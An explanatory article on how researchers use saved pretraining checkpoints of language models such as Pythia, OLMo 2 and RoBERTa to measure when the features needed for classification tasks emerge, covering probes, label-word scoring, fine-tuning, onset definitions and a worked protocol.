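# Using Pretraining Checkpoints to Study When a Language Model Acquires the Features Needed for Classification

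## What are pretraining checkpoints, and what are the features a classifier needs?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible word is at a given place in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which engineers feed the network a large body of text and adjust the weights to improve its estimates. During pretraining, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can later give each checkpoint the same classification task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and plot the score against training time. They use the curve to identify when the model acquired what the task needs.

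### Tokens, steps and checkpoints

Before a model can process a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models learn by next-word prediction. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next. For a text of *T* tokens, the quantity that training lowers, the loss, is

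$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

An older family, which includes BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, learns by masked-word prediction, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Neither kind of training uses labels such as "favourable". But a model that has to continue "The plot was thin, the jokes were stale and the acting was" will do better if its internal state represents the review as negative, because "wooden" is then a more likely next word than "superb". Pretraining can therefore produce the features a classifier needs even though nobody trained the model to classify.

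A training step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, which makes 2,097,152 tokens a step and just under 300 billion tokens over the full 143,000 steps. The batch sizes in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) work out at about 4.2 million tokens a step for the model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 8.4 million for the one with 13 billion. Step 10,000 therefore comes after 21 billion tokens in Pythia, 42 billion in the smaller OLMo 2 model and 84 billion in the larger one, so comparing models by step number alone can mislead.

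Engineers save checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a crash. Resuming requires both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that works out each update. This state includes running averages from earlier steps. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) released both. Researchers need the optimizer state if they want to continue training from a checkpoint, perhaps on different data, but they can test a checkpoint with the weights alone.

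### Hidden states, features and separability

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a list of numbers for the token, its hidden state, by adding something to the list from the layer below: first information from other tokens (the attention part), then the result of a further calculation on the token's own list (the feed-forward part, or MLP). With LN for a rescaling of the numbers, layer ℓ computes

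$$h' = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})),\qquad h_\ell = h'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h')).$$

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. We can picture each hidden state as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. To get one point for a whole sentence, researchers can, for example, take the hidden state of its last token or average the hidden states of all its tokens.

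A feature is a property of the text that the model's hidden states represent, usually as a direction in their vector space. The further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the checkpoints of Pythia models. They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to a range of tokens with a related meaning. They found that token-level features were already present at the first checkpoints, while concept-level features formed gradually. One would expect token-level features this early, since even random weights give different words different hidden states. A classifier that has to recognise hostility in many wordings needs features closer to the concept level.

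Classification means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of classes. With two classes, such as "favourable" and "hostile", the simplest classifier computes *w · h + b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a direction and *b* is a number. It labels the text "favourable" if the result is above zero and "hostile" if it is below. Two sets of hidden states are linearly separable if some choice of *w* and *b* classifies them all correctly. In two dimensions, this means a straight line can divide the sets.

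The grids plot invented hidden states, simplified to two numbers each, for six favourable and six hostile sentences about films. The sentences come in pairs that differ by one word ("The ending was clever", "The ending was clumsy"). A plus marks each favourable sentence, and a minus marks each hostile one.

```
   early checkpoint             later checkpoint

5 | .  .  .  +  .  .         5 | .  .  +  .  +  .
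4 | .  +  .  -  .  +         4 | -  .  .  +  .  +
3 | .  -  -  .  .  -         3 | .  -  .  .  +  .
2 | -  .  +  .  -  .         2 | -  .  -  .  .  +
1 | +  .  .  .  +  .         1 | .  -  .  -  .  .
    1  2  3  4  5  6             1  2  3  4  5  6
```

At the early checkpoint, the hidden states mostly reflect the words that a pair has in common, so the two members of each pair are adjacent in the same column. No line separates the pluses from the minuses, because the minus at (3, 3) lies inside the polygon that the pluses form, and any line with all the pluses on one side has that minus on the same side. The best line gets eight of the twelve right, while guessing would get six on average. At the later checkpoint, the two numbers add up to at least 8 for every favourable sentence and at most 5 for every hostile one, so the line where they add up to 6.5 separates the classes. The classifier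 can now use the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a feature.

In a space of *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can divide *d* + 1 points into two groups in any way, as long as the points don't all lie in one hyperplane. So it can almost always separate the hidden states of twelve sentences in 1,024 dimensions, even if the labels are random. This is why researchers fit the classifier on one set of sentences and test it on another.

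### From two checkpoints to a date

Suppose a classifier fails on new sentences at one checkpoint and succeeds at the next. The network's design, the sentences and the test are the same at both checkpoints. Only the weights differ, and only training has changed them, so the model acquired something relevant to the task between the two checkpoints. The method depends on this inference, and the gap between checkpoints limits its precision. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of a skill as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold. The study sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens of training, which places an onset to within tens of billions of tokens.

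Checkpoint scores can mislead about when a model acquires the features a classifier needs. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn much of a task from hidden states that only identify the words, so it may succeed before pretraining has contributed anything. A test that relies on the model's own outputs may instead date the features too late, because the hidden states may separate the classes well before the answers do. The training schedule can also affect the score. Engineers shrink the weight updates towards the end of a run, which can change the score even when the model is learning little that is new.

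*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) was the first study of this kind. Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on Wikipedia for 50 epochs (passes through the training text). They also trained separate networks to predict linguistic labels, and after each epoch they measured how strongly the language model's hidden states correlated with those of the label predictors. The language model came to resemble the part-of-speech predictor early and the topic predictor only later. They had also tried classifiers on the hidden states, but judged them unsuitable because the scores barely changed while the language model improved. They suspected that memorisation was the cause. The timing of the measurements may also have contributed. Each epoch covered 227 million tokens in batches of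 1,400, or about 160,000 updates, so a distinction that the model learned quickly would have been in place before the first measurement.

Later teams returned to classifiers and took measurements earlier in pretraining. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) pretrained an ALBERT model for a million steps, for about $700, and found that the model gained most of its usefulness for classification in the first quarter of those steps. They had 1,000 checkpoints to store, so they chose ALBERT because its layers share weights, which keeps each checkpoint small. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, saved about 62 checkpoints and named the method "probing across time". They found that their model learned linguistic knowledge before factual knowledge.

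### The open checkpoint suites

All of these researchers had to pretrain a model themselves, because developers seldom published more than the final weights. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints available for the best-known model families, using the model with the fewest in each family. GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had one, OPT had two, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had 30. Pythia has 154 for every model: the untrained network at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on in powers of two up to 512, then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. If a large model passes a test at step 5,000 and a small one does not, the difference cannot come from the text they were trained on up to that step.

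A single run's results may still be due to chance, either in its random starting weights or in the order of its training text. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs, bringing five of the smaller model sizes to ten runs each. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the 160-million-parameter model also has runs that vary only the starting weights or only the order of the text.

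Newer suites follow models through far more text.

| Models | Parameters | Tokens in main pretraining | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model |
| LLM360 Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion | thousands in all |
| OLMo 2 1B early-training series | 1 billion | about 78 billion | every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps |
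| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | every intermediate checkpoint |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps |

The last four come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The first model in the series, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for looking up the text used at each training step. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents the newest suite as a successor to Pythia for a newer generation of models.

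These suites have irregularities that affect curves plotted from their checkpoints. In *Stage clarifications*, a forum thread about the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the user Neelectric listed extra checkpoints at odd places such as step 150 and gaps at steps such as 100,000. An Ai2 researcher replied that no strict rule governed the spacing. OLMo 2's training data also changes late in training, when a shorter second stage brings in selected web pages and material for mathematics. Walsh and colleagues ran that stage three times for the 7-billion model and averaged the resulting weights, so the published final model does not come from any single run. OLMo 3 has a third stage, for long documents, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints of all three.

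The spacing between checkpoints matters most early in pretraining. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) tracked nine language tasks through the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that other researchers had pretrained for two million steps from different random starts. Scores on many of the tasks had already levelled off by the first trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, so the team retrained five of the models from their original starting weights and saved 29 further checkpoints from each within those 20,000 steps. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

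Amber's evenly spaced checkpoints have the same problem. In the time Amber took to read its first 3.5 billion tokens, a Pythia model would have passed eleven trained checkpoints. Ai2 later addressed the problem for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by restarting training from the original step 0 and saving the dense early series in the table. According to the card for that series, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, the rerun does not reproduce the first run exactly because large training runs are not fully deterministic. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can measure how far they differ at those steps.

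Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and researchers who test only some of them tend to sample more densely early in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 13 of them from the first 3,000 steps, which make up about two per cent of the run.

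## How is a model scored at each checkpoint?

Researchers score checkpoints in three main ways. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the label words, train a linear probe on its hidden states, or fine-tune all its weights on labelled examples. The same checkpoint can fail one test and pass another, so the training step at which a model "learned sentiment" depends on the test as well as on the model. In the formulas below, the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and θ*ₜ* stands for the model's weights at training step *t*.

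### Comparing the probabilities of label words

The researcher turns each review into a prompt that a label word would complete, such as "Review: The jokes were stale. Sentiment:". The checkpoint's prediction is the label word to which it gives the higher probability as the next token:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c}\ \log p_{\theta_t}(v_c\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *v_c* is the label word for class *c*. The score is the share of test reviews that the model classifies correctly. If a checkpoint gives "positive" a probability of 1.7% and "negative" 2.7%, the prediction is "negative", even though more than 95% of the probability is on other words.

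Ignoring words other than the labels makes a large difference for models that haven't been trained to answer questions. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tested a pretrained model on MNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The final checkpoint scored zero when it had to write its answer and 32.7% when they compared the labels' scores. Comparing scores always produces a valid answer, but 32.7% is about what guessing among three classes would get, so the result showed no sign of skill. After fine-tuning, the two methods gave results within a percentage point of each other.

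Few-shot prompting puts a few labelled reviews before the one to be classified. The formula stays the same, but *x* now includes these examples. They show the checkpoint which words count as answers, so they can raise the score even if they don't make it any better at recognizing sentiment. Sun and Dredze tried zero, two, four and six examples and chose four.

Label words cause trouble of their own. To a tokenizer, "yes" with a space in front is a different token from "yes" without one, and Sun and Dredze accepted both. Some labels take up several tokens, in which case the log-probabilities add up:

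$$\log p(v\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(v_i\mid x,v_1,\dots,v_{i-1})$$

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. The simplest fix is to use labels of one token each. Another is to divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, *n*, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* does in one of its tests. The same study adds a closing token, such as a full stop, when it compares word forms. Without the full stop, "book" after "I love" can get a high probability because the sentence might continue with "book clubs".

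A masked-word model such as RoBERTa can fill a hidden slot with a label in much the same way. It can also score whole sentences. In the RoBERTa study, Liu and colleagues hid one word at a time and averaged the log-probabilities of the hidden words:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

The model passes an item if "Aaron broke the unicycle" gets a higher score than "Aaron broken the unicycle".

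A high score on any of these tests means the checkpoint's own output favours the right answer, given this prompt and these labels. A low score is harder to interpret. For example, a checkpoint that always gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative" gets 50% on a balanced test set, even if it gives "positive" a higher probability after favourable reviews than after unfavourable ones.

### Training a linear probe on fixed hidden states

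For a probe, the researcher runs every text through the checkpoint once and stores the hidden states of each layer. Let *z_ℓ(x)* be the vector that layer ℓ gives for text *x*. The probe computes a probability that the text is positive,

$$q_\ell(x)=\sigma\big(w_\ell\cdot z_\ell(x)+b_\ell\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

and training picks the *w_ℓ* and *b_ℓ* that minimise its error on *N* labelled texts, where *y_i* is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one:

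$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log q_\ell(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-q_\ell(x_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2$$

The last term is an optional penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training texts. The language model's weights θ*ₜ* do not change. The score is the probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies this procedure to 37 checkpoints from the early-training series of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One dataset has 200 pairs of sentences, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, trained one probe for each of the 16 layers on 160 pairs, and tested it on the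 other 40. Each probe was trained for 50 passes through the training pairs, without a penalty term. All the study's experiments, including some on a 7-billion-parameter model, took about six hours on a laptop.

Researchers usually train a new probe at every checkpoint, because a direction that separates the classes at one checkpoint may not do so at another. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared a fixed probe with refitted ones while a pretrained model was trained further on code. The accuracy of the probe fitted once, at the start, fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of the refitted probes fell only to 79.2%. Using only the fixed probe would have made the model appear to lose more information than it did.

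A high probe score means that a linear classifier can recover the distinction from the hidden states at that layer, but not that the model itself uses the distinction. Testing whether the distinction comes from pretraining requires controls such as an untrained baseline.

### Fine-tuning the whole checkpoint

In fine-tuning, training changes the language model too. The researcher adds a matrix *W* with one row for each class, which turns the text's vector into class scores, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The loss is

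$$L(\theta,W)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W z_\theta(x_i)\big)_{y_i}$$

and, in its simplest form, each update moves both sets of weights a small distance η downhill, starting from the checkpoint:

$$(\theta,W)^{(k+1)}=(\theta,W)^{(k)}-\eta\,\nabla L\big((\theta,W)^{(k)}\big),\qquad \theta^{(0)}=\theta_t$$

If fine-tuning changed only *W* and left θ at θ*ₜ*, it would be a linear probe. Because θ also changes, the model can build features during fine-tuning that were missing at the checkpoint. A high score therefore means that the checkpoint's weights are a good starting point for learning the task from *N* examples in a given number of updates. The fair baseline is a model fine-tuned in the same way on the same examples from step 0, before any pretraining.

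Sun and Dredze fine-tuned on 6,000 examples per task for three epochs, in batches of eight, and chose the learning rate from three values. Their project took about 1,100 hours on data-centre GPUs, which helps explain why fine-tuning curves tend to have few points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only 14 of the RoBERTa checkpoints they had probed. They used the same settings for every checkpoint of a task because a separate search for each would have taken too much computing. Shared settings may suit some checkpoints better than others.

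LoRA probing is a middle option between a probe and full fine-tuning, and it takes less compute than full fine-tuning. *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) introduces the term and applies the method to 24 stages of OLMo 2's pretraining. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix *M* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *M + BA*. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training about 16,000 numbers instead of about a million. The model can still learn new features this way, so the result means much the same as a fine-tuning score.

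### Choices that move the curve

A probe study has to reduce the results from many layers to one score per checkpoint. Choosing the layer with the best test accuracy at each checkpoint inflates that score. On 80 test sentences, a probe that only guesses averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. The best of 16 such probes would average about 60% if their errors were independent. Errors in neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is largest and does the most harm at early checkpoints, where there is little to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier sweeps because of this inflation. They instead used a fixed middle layer in some experiments and a layer chosen on separate validation data in others.

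Reblitz-Richardson avoids choosing a layer by averaging accuracy over all of them. This makes features that only a few layers represent appear to emerge later. If four of 16 layers reach 90% and the rest stay at 55%, the average is below 64%. Liu and colleagues let the probe learn how much weight to give each layer, which avoids this problem but makes it impossible to tell where in the model a change took place.

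The way of reducing a text to one vector matters too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the two usual ways, last token and average, on text that a model has written:

$$z_{\text{last}}=h_T,\qquad z_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

In a next-word model, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. Linear probes in *Monkey Jump* (2026) reached 82–90% accuracy from a token near the end and 47–57% from the first token. Averaging the hidden states across tokens raised the late token's score by one to three percentage points. With fine-tuned models, the better method can depend on the dataset. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares averaging with using the last token on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels.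 Averaging scored higher on a task with five classes (0.864 against 0.853), and the last token scored higher on a task with 14 (0.866 against 0.851). These differences are small, but averaging also loses much of the word order. Reblitz-Richardson suspects this may be why probes for distinctions that depend on several words levelled off at around 77%.

A larger probe can learn more of the task by itself. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network. Even on a randomly initialised RoBERTa, it scored much higher than the linear probe and in some cases came close to the top score. A curve that starts that high cannot show when the model learned the task, so they kept the linear probe. Even a linear probe has thousands of weights to fit when the hidden states are long. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore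 compresses each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe. It computes the compression from the training texts alone, so the test texts don't influence the probe.

With more labelled training examples, a probe or a fine-tuned model can reach a given accuracy from weaker features, so the onset moves earlier. Having fewer test examples makes the accuracy curve noisier. When Reblitz-Richardson split one dataset into six moral categories, each category had only 16 test sentences, so a single sentence changed accuracy by more than six percentage points. The random split between training and test examples can also move the onset. On the pairs about motives and consequences, the onset came at step 4,000 for two random seeds and step 7,000 for two others, though the seeds changed the probe's starting weights as well as the split.

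Splitting related sentences between the training and test sets can distort the probe's accuracy. Suppose "The ending was clever" is in the training set and "The ending was clumsy" is in the test set. At an early checkpoint their hidden states are nearly the same, so the probe tends to give the test sentence the training sentence's label, which is wrong. Accuracy can fall below 50%, which makes the later rise look bigger than it is. If the related texts share a label, as two paraphrases of one review do, splitting them raises accuracy instead. Assigning whole pairs or groups to one side of the split avoids both problems.

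### Turning a curve into an onset

Let *s(t)* be the score at step *t*, and *s*<sub>max</sub> the best score at any checkpoint. Researchers define onset as the first checkpoint at which the score reaches one of these thresholds:

$$\text{fixed: } s(t)\ge\tau$$

$$\text{share of the best score: } s(t)\ge\alpha\, s_{\max}$$

$$\text{share of the gain: } s(t)\ge s(0)+\alpha\,\big(s_{\max}-s(0)\big)$$

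Take two invented tasks, each with two equally common classes, so that guessing gets 50%.

| Step | 0 | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, accuracy (%) | 50 | 62 | 78 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Task B, accuracy (%) | 50 | 51 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 60 |

The three definitions give these onsets:

| Definition | Score A needs | Onset of A | Score B needs | Onset of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
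| Fixed, 70% | 70 | 2k | 70 | never |
| 90% of the best score | 82.8 | 4k | 54 | 4k |
| 90% of the gain over step 0 | 87.8 | 4k | 59 | 8k |

Measured by share of the best score, the model learns both tasks at the same time, though at that point it scores 88% on A and 56% on B. The untrained model's 50% is already 83% of B's best score, so setting the share at 80% would put B's onset at step 0, ahead of A's at step 2,000. Something similar happened in the RoBERTa study. On a task that asks whether a chicken "never", "rarely" or "always" has horns, the model did best before any training, so any share of the best score puts the onset at step 0.

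Subtracting the step-0 score solves that problem, but it makes a gain of ten points look the same as a gain of 42. The wording of results also becomes important, because a share of the gain differs from a share of the best score. Liu and colleagues define progress as a share of the best score, yet they describe one result as 97% of the improvement. On task B, the model reaches 97% of its best score at step 8,000 but doesn't reach 97% of its gain until step 16,000.

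Both relative definitions depend on where the curve ends. If B reached 75% at step 32,000, its onset by share of the gain would move from step 8,000 to step 32,000, whereas continuing the run would not change A's fixed-threshold onset. A fixed threshold is not equally demanding across tasks, since 70% is a modest score with two classes and a good one with ten. The choice of definition can change the order in which a model appears to learn its tasks.

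Some onsets lie outside the range of the measurements. In their study of skills across model families, Liu and colleagues assigned an onset of 1,001 billion tokens to every task that a model never learned in its run of one trillion. That value is enough for ranking tasks but should not be included in an average. Ravulapalli and Chadha found one probe already above its baseline at the first checkpoint they tested, so its onset could have been any time before that. Noise can also push a score over a threshold for a single checkpoint. Liu and colleagues guarded against this in one analysis by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

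### A protocol for a public model

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters is small enough to run on a home computer. A reader could find when during pretraining it learns to distinguish two classes as follows.

1. Before scoring anything, write down the checkpoints, the prompt, the label words, the way of pooling tokens, the rule for choosing a layer, the probe's settings, the random seeds and the definition of onset with its threshold. Steps 0, 64, 256, 512, 1k, 2k, 4k, 8k, 16k, 32k, 64k and 143k are a reasonable set.

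2. Download the checkpoints and compute a hash of each weight file, a short fingerprint of its contents. No two should match. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports Pythia checkpoints with 2.8 billion parameters that had different labels but identical weights, and Ravulapalli and Chadha left that size out. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes a checkpoint defect in the 1-billion-parameter model as well.

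3. Collect about 1,000 sentence pairs and split them by pair: 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. With 400 test sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.5 points. A rise like task B's from 56% to 59% could then be chance.

4. Score the label words with no examples and with the same four examples at every checkpoint. Save the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities for each sentence as well as the accuracy, because a checkpoint that always prefers one label may still have informative differences.

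5. Store the last token's hidden state at all 24 layers and train a new linear probe for each layer and checkpoint. Choose the layer and the penalty λ on the validation pairs, then run the chosen probe once on the test pairs.

6. Train a classifier on word counts alone, with the same split, to get the lexical floor. Plot it beside the probe's curve, along with the score from guessing.

7. If there is computing time left, fine-tune four or five of the checkpoints, including step 0, with the same examples, learning rate and number of updates.

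8. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with at least five random splits. Report each onset as an interval, such as "after step 1,000 and by step 2,000", and show how far it moves between splits and between the three definitions.

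## How much pretraining do common classification tasks need?

On the easiest tasks, a model can get close to its best score when fine-tuned from a checkpoint a sixth to a third of the way through pretraining. Tasks that depend on common sense need more than half of pretraining, while some topic tasks need hardly any. Most of the evidence comes from 2020 and 2021 and covers models with 12 to 125 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 add curves for models up to about ten times larger.

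### Fine-tuned scores over a pretraining run

Liu and colleagues trained their copy of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, for a million steps on 46 billion tokens of news, web pages, stories, books and Wikipedia. The model went through this text almost three times. They saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, and more often during the first 12,800. At each checkpoint they ran five suites of tests that don't change the model's weights, and they fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints on eight benchmarks. For each test they recorded how much of the run had passed when the model reached 97% of its best score.

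| Test | What the model has to do | Share of the run needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA, fine-tuned | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | 16% |
| LKT, linear probes | Label words with their part of speech, syntactic links and so on | 20% |
| SST-2, fine-tuned | Tell positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones | 32% |
| BLiMP, no training | Score a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one | 36% |
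| MNLI, WNLI, MRPC and SQuAD, fine-tuned | Compare two sentences, or find an answer in a passage | More than the linguistic probes, less than the factual ones |
| LAMA and CAT, no training | Fill in a missing fact, or prefer the sentence that makes sense | Mostly over half |
| ReCoRD and WSC, fine-tuned | Answer questions or resolve pronouns using common sense | The most, with WSC later than every probe suite |

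The fifth suite, oLMpics, tests reasoning, and on many of its tasks the model never learned much. For example, its accuracy at picking the larger of two objects was no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues describe CoLA and SST-2 as faster than both LKT and BLiMP. Their percentages support this only for CoLA, since SST-2 came before BLiMP but after LKT. Even CoLA's lead over LKT is doubtful, because the two marks differ by only 4% of the run, and fourteen checkpoints spread evenly over a million steps would be about 70,000 steps, or 7% of the run, apart. The model reached CoLA's mark after about 20 billion tokens and SST-2's after about 41 billion, both before it had seen all of its training text once.

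The need for common sense helps to explain why some tasks take more pretraining. WNLI has the same format as MNLI but requires more common sense, and it took longer to learn. SQuAD and ReCoRD are both question-answering tasks, and ReCoRD, which requires more common sense, also took longer. These results fit the slow progress on LAMA and CAT. A task's format is therefore a poor predictor of how much pretraining it needs.

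Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of their ALBERT model, which has only 12 million parameters, taken every 50,000 steps during pretraining. They used eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a standard benchmark that includes CoLA, SST-2, MNLI and MRPC. The average score was 80.23 at step 250,000 and never rose above 81.50. The remaining 750,000 steps took about six of the eight days of training and added at most 1.3 points. The scores of BERT and a related model, ELECTRA, followed a similar pattern, rising sharply in the first 100,000 steps and slowly after that.

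In Chiang and colleagues' curves, the GLUE average kept rising slowly as pretraining proceeded, although they write in their abstract that performance on such tasks does not generally improve. Two tasks gained clearly after step 250,000: MNLI and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The curves for RTE, STS-B and MRPC are hard to read as measures of pretraining alone, because for these tasks, which have between 2,400 and 5,700 training examples each, they started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI's 393,000 examples.

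Liu and colleagues found that factual and commonsense knowledge did improve during pretraining. They present this as a disagreement with the ALBERT study by Chiang and colleagues, and attribute it to the choice of probes. Chiang and colleagues had tested facts with part of a single dataset, T-REx. RoBERTa also levelled off early on T-REx, but its scores on two other sets of questions kept rising. This explanation concerns what the models know without fine-tuning, and the studies largely agree on fine-tuned scores. By Liu and colleagues' measure, 97% of ALBERT's best GLUE average is 79.1, and ALBERT had passed that score by a quarter of the way through its run. But its batches were twice as large as RoBERTa's, so by then it had processed as many sequences as RoBERTa did in half a run.

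MNLI is the exception. ALBERT kept improving on it, while RoBERTa's score fell towards the end of pretraining. Liu and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining does not always improve results after fine-tuning. However, the shared fine-tuning settings may have suited the late checkpoints less well.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a clearer rise and fall in *PATTON*. They continued pretraining a finished BERT model on descriptions of 314,448 sports products from Amazon and on links between products that shoppers often view together. They then fine-tuned checkpoints on four tasks. Performance generally improved with more pretraining on three of them: retrieving a product's category from thousands of names, reranking a shortlist of categories, and predicting which products people buy together. Performance on the fourth, sorting products into 16 broad classes, improved and then got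 worse.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted the product network. It may instead have been specialising, since part of the extra pretraining was predicting links between products, which is more like one of the tasks that kept improving than like classifying products. The classification task also had only eight labelled examples per class, so fine-tuning could do little to compensate for hidden states that had become less suitable. Because the model started from BERT, the curve doesn't show what would happen in a run from random weights.

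### What a classifier can do from the words alone

These curves don't show how much of a score depends on pretraining. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) lists scores for linear probes trained on GPT-2, a next-word model with 117 million parameters, beside published scores for classifiers that only count short sequences of words. On film reviews, GPT-2 gets 87.5% and word-sequence counts get 80.9%. The counts score higher on AG News, where the classifier sorts articles into four topics (92.4% to 90.7%), and on DBPedia, which has 14 classes (98.6% to 97.2%).

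With enough labelled examples, a topic classifier may need no pretraining. AG News has more than 100,000 training articles, enough for a classifier to learn which words belong to which topic. Saunshi and colleagues note that classifiers that count word sequences do less well on small datasets, because they have so many different sequences to weigh. Pretraining can help there by giving words with related meanings similar hidden states, so what a classifier learns about one word carries over to others.

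Very early checkpoints show the same difference between tasks. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports fine-tuned scores for checkpoints of a masked language model with 610 million parameters, the earliest from step 1,000.

| Step | SST-2 (%) | QQP (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.1 | 73.8 | 45.9 |
| 2,000 | 81.4 | 73.9 | 49.4 |
| 5,000 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 56.9 |

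The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The SST-2 score at step 1,000 is about the same as a word-counting classifier gets on a smaller version of that dataset. Over the next 4,000 steps it rises by one point, which is not much more than the reported margin of 0.6 to 0.8. The MNLI score rises by 11 points in the same period. MNLI labels depend on how two sentences relate, so knowing which words they contain helps much less.

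This makes 97% of the best score an easy mark to reach for sentiment. If a model scores 81% on SST-2 from the words alone and eventually reaches 92%, it passes the mark at 89.2%, after only three quarters of the improvement. The 32% that Liu and colleagues report for SST-2 may therefore make sentiment look easier to learn than it is.

### Longer training or more text

Later checkpoints in a run have had both more updates and more text, so comparing checkpoints cannot separate the two effects. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text instead. They tested 12 finished RoBERTa models, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the original RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained models.

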